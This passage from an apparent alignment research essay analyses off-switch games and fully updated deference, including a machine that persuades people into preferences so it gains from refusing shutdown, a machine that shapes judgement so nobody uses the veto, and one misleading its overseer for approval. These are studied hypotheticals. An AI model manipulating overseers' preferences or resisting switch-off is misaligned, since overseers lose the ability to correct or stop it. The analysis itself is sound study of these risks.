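Fully updated deference assumes that people already have preferences for the machine to learn. Suppose the machine can instead talk people into wanting A, which again lowers its payoff by 0.5. If its goal is to serve what they wanted all along, persuading them gives an expected payoff of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, because they wanted A only half the time. That is less than it expects from an honest question. If its goal is to serve whatever they end up wanting, persuading them gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. With this second goal, the advantage of refusing to be switched off rises to 3.9, from 1.9 when the machine could only ask. This is Armstrong and colleagues' riggable learning process with an off switch added.

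Tying the machine to people's original wishes removes that gain but brings back reward lock-in. Once the machine has learned those wishes, it can infer from a later objection only that people have changed, so it has no reason to let them switch it off, even if they changed for good reasons.

Influence also weakens the safeguard Russell describes in the exchange, in which the machine announces its plans and people may veto them. The veto works only if people's judgement is independent of the machine. A machine that could change their minds before the announcement would never need to resist the off switch, because nobody would try to use it. Yudkowsky's objection concerns machines that stop deferring, but a machine that always defers to people it can persuade is not much safer.

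Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper adds a harder version of the problem, in which Bob's reward functions still conflict when there is nothing left to learn. A machine that is uncertain about human wishes has a reason to consult people about facts they know and it does not. Which version of Bob should count isn't such a fact unless the designers decide that Bob settles it, and then they have to decide which version of him gets to settle it.

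So influenceable preferences do make the problem of fully updated deference worse. People whose preferences keep changing give a machine a reason never to stop observing them, but it can observe them without letting them switch it off.

### Did recommender systems make the topic publishable?

Hadfield-Menell recalled that in 2015 some of the motivation for assistance games could not have got past reviewers. Recommender systems may have given later authors a motivation that reviewers would accept. Feeds were in the news, users are easy to simulate, and a reviewer can accept that a platform might change its users' tastes without accepting anything about AGI. This is conjecture, since no published evidence shows that the framing helped any of these papers through review.

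The table gives little support to the idea that focusing on recommender systems helped papers get published. Krueger and colleagues made content recommendation the main example in their abstract, and theirs is the only paper that did not appear at a main conference. *Performative Prediction*, which appeared at ICML in 2020, presents its subject as a problem in statistics and mentions recommendations only as one example among several. Armstrong and colleagues published at IJCAI using the example of a child asking its parents about careers. None of the four papers since 2024 depends on recommenders. A fair test would compare the reviews of accepted and rejected submissions, including those that authors rewrote between attempts.

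Using recommenders as the example probably affected what researchers studied, whether or not it helped papers get accepted. A recommender picks from a fixed list of items and influences customers, who have no say in how it works. Yudkowsky's item 20 concerns the system's operators, who rate it, decide whether to trust it and can switch it off. Lang and colleagues studied people in that position but held the raters' values fixed. Farquhar and colleagues also studied such people in their work on one-step training, but they relied on an overseer whose approval the system could still try to win by misleading that overseer.
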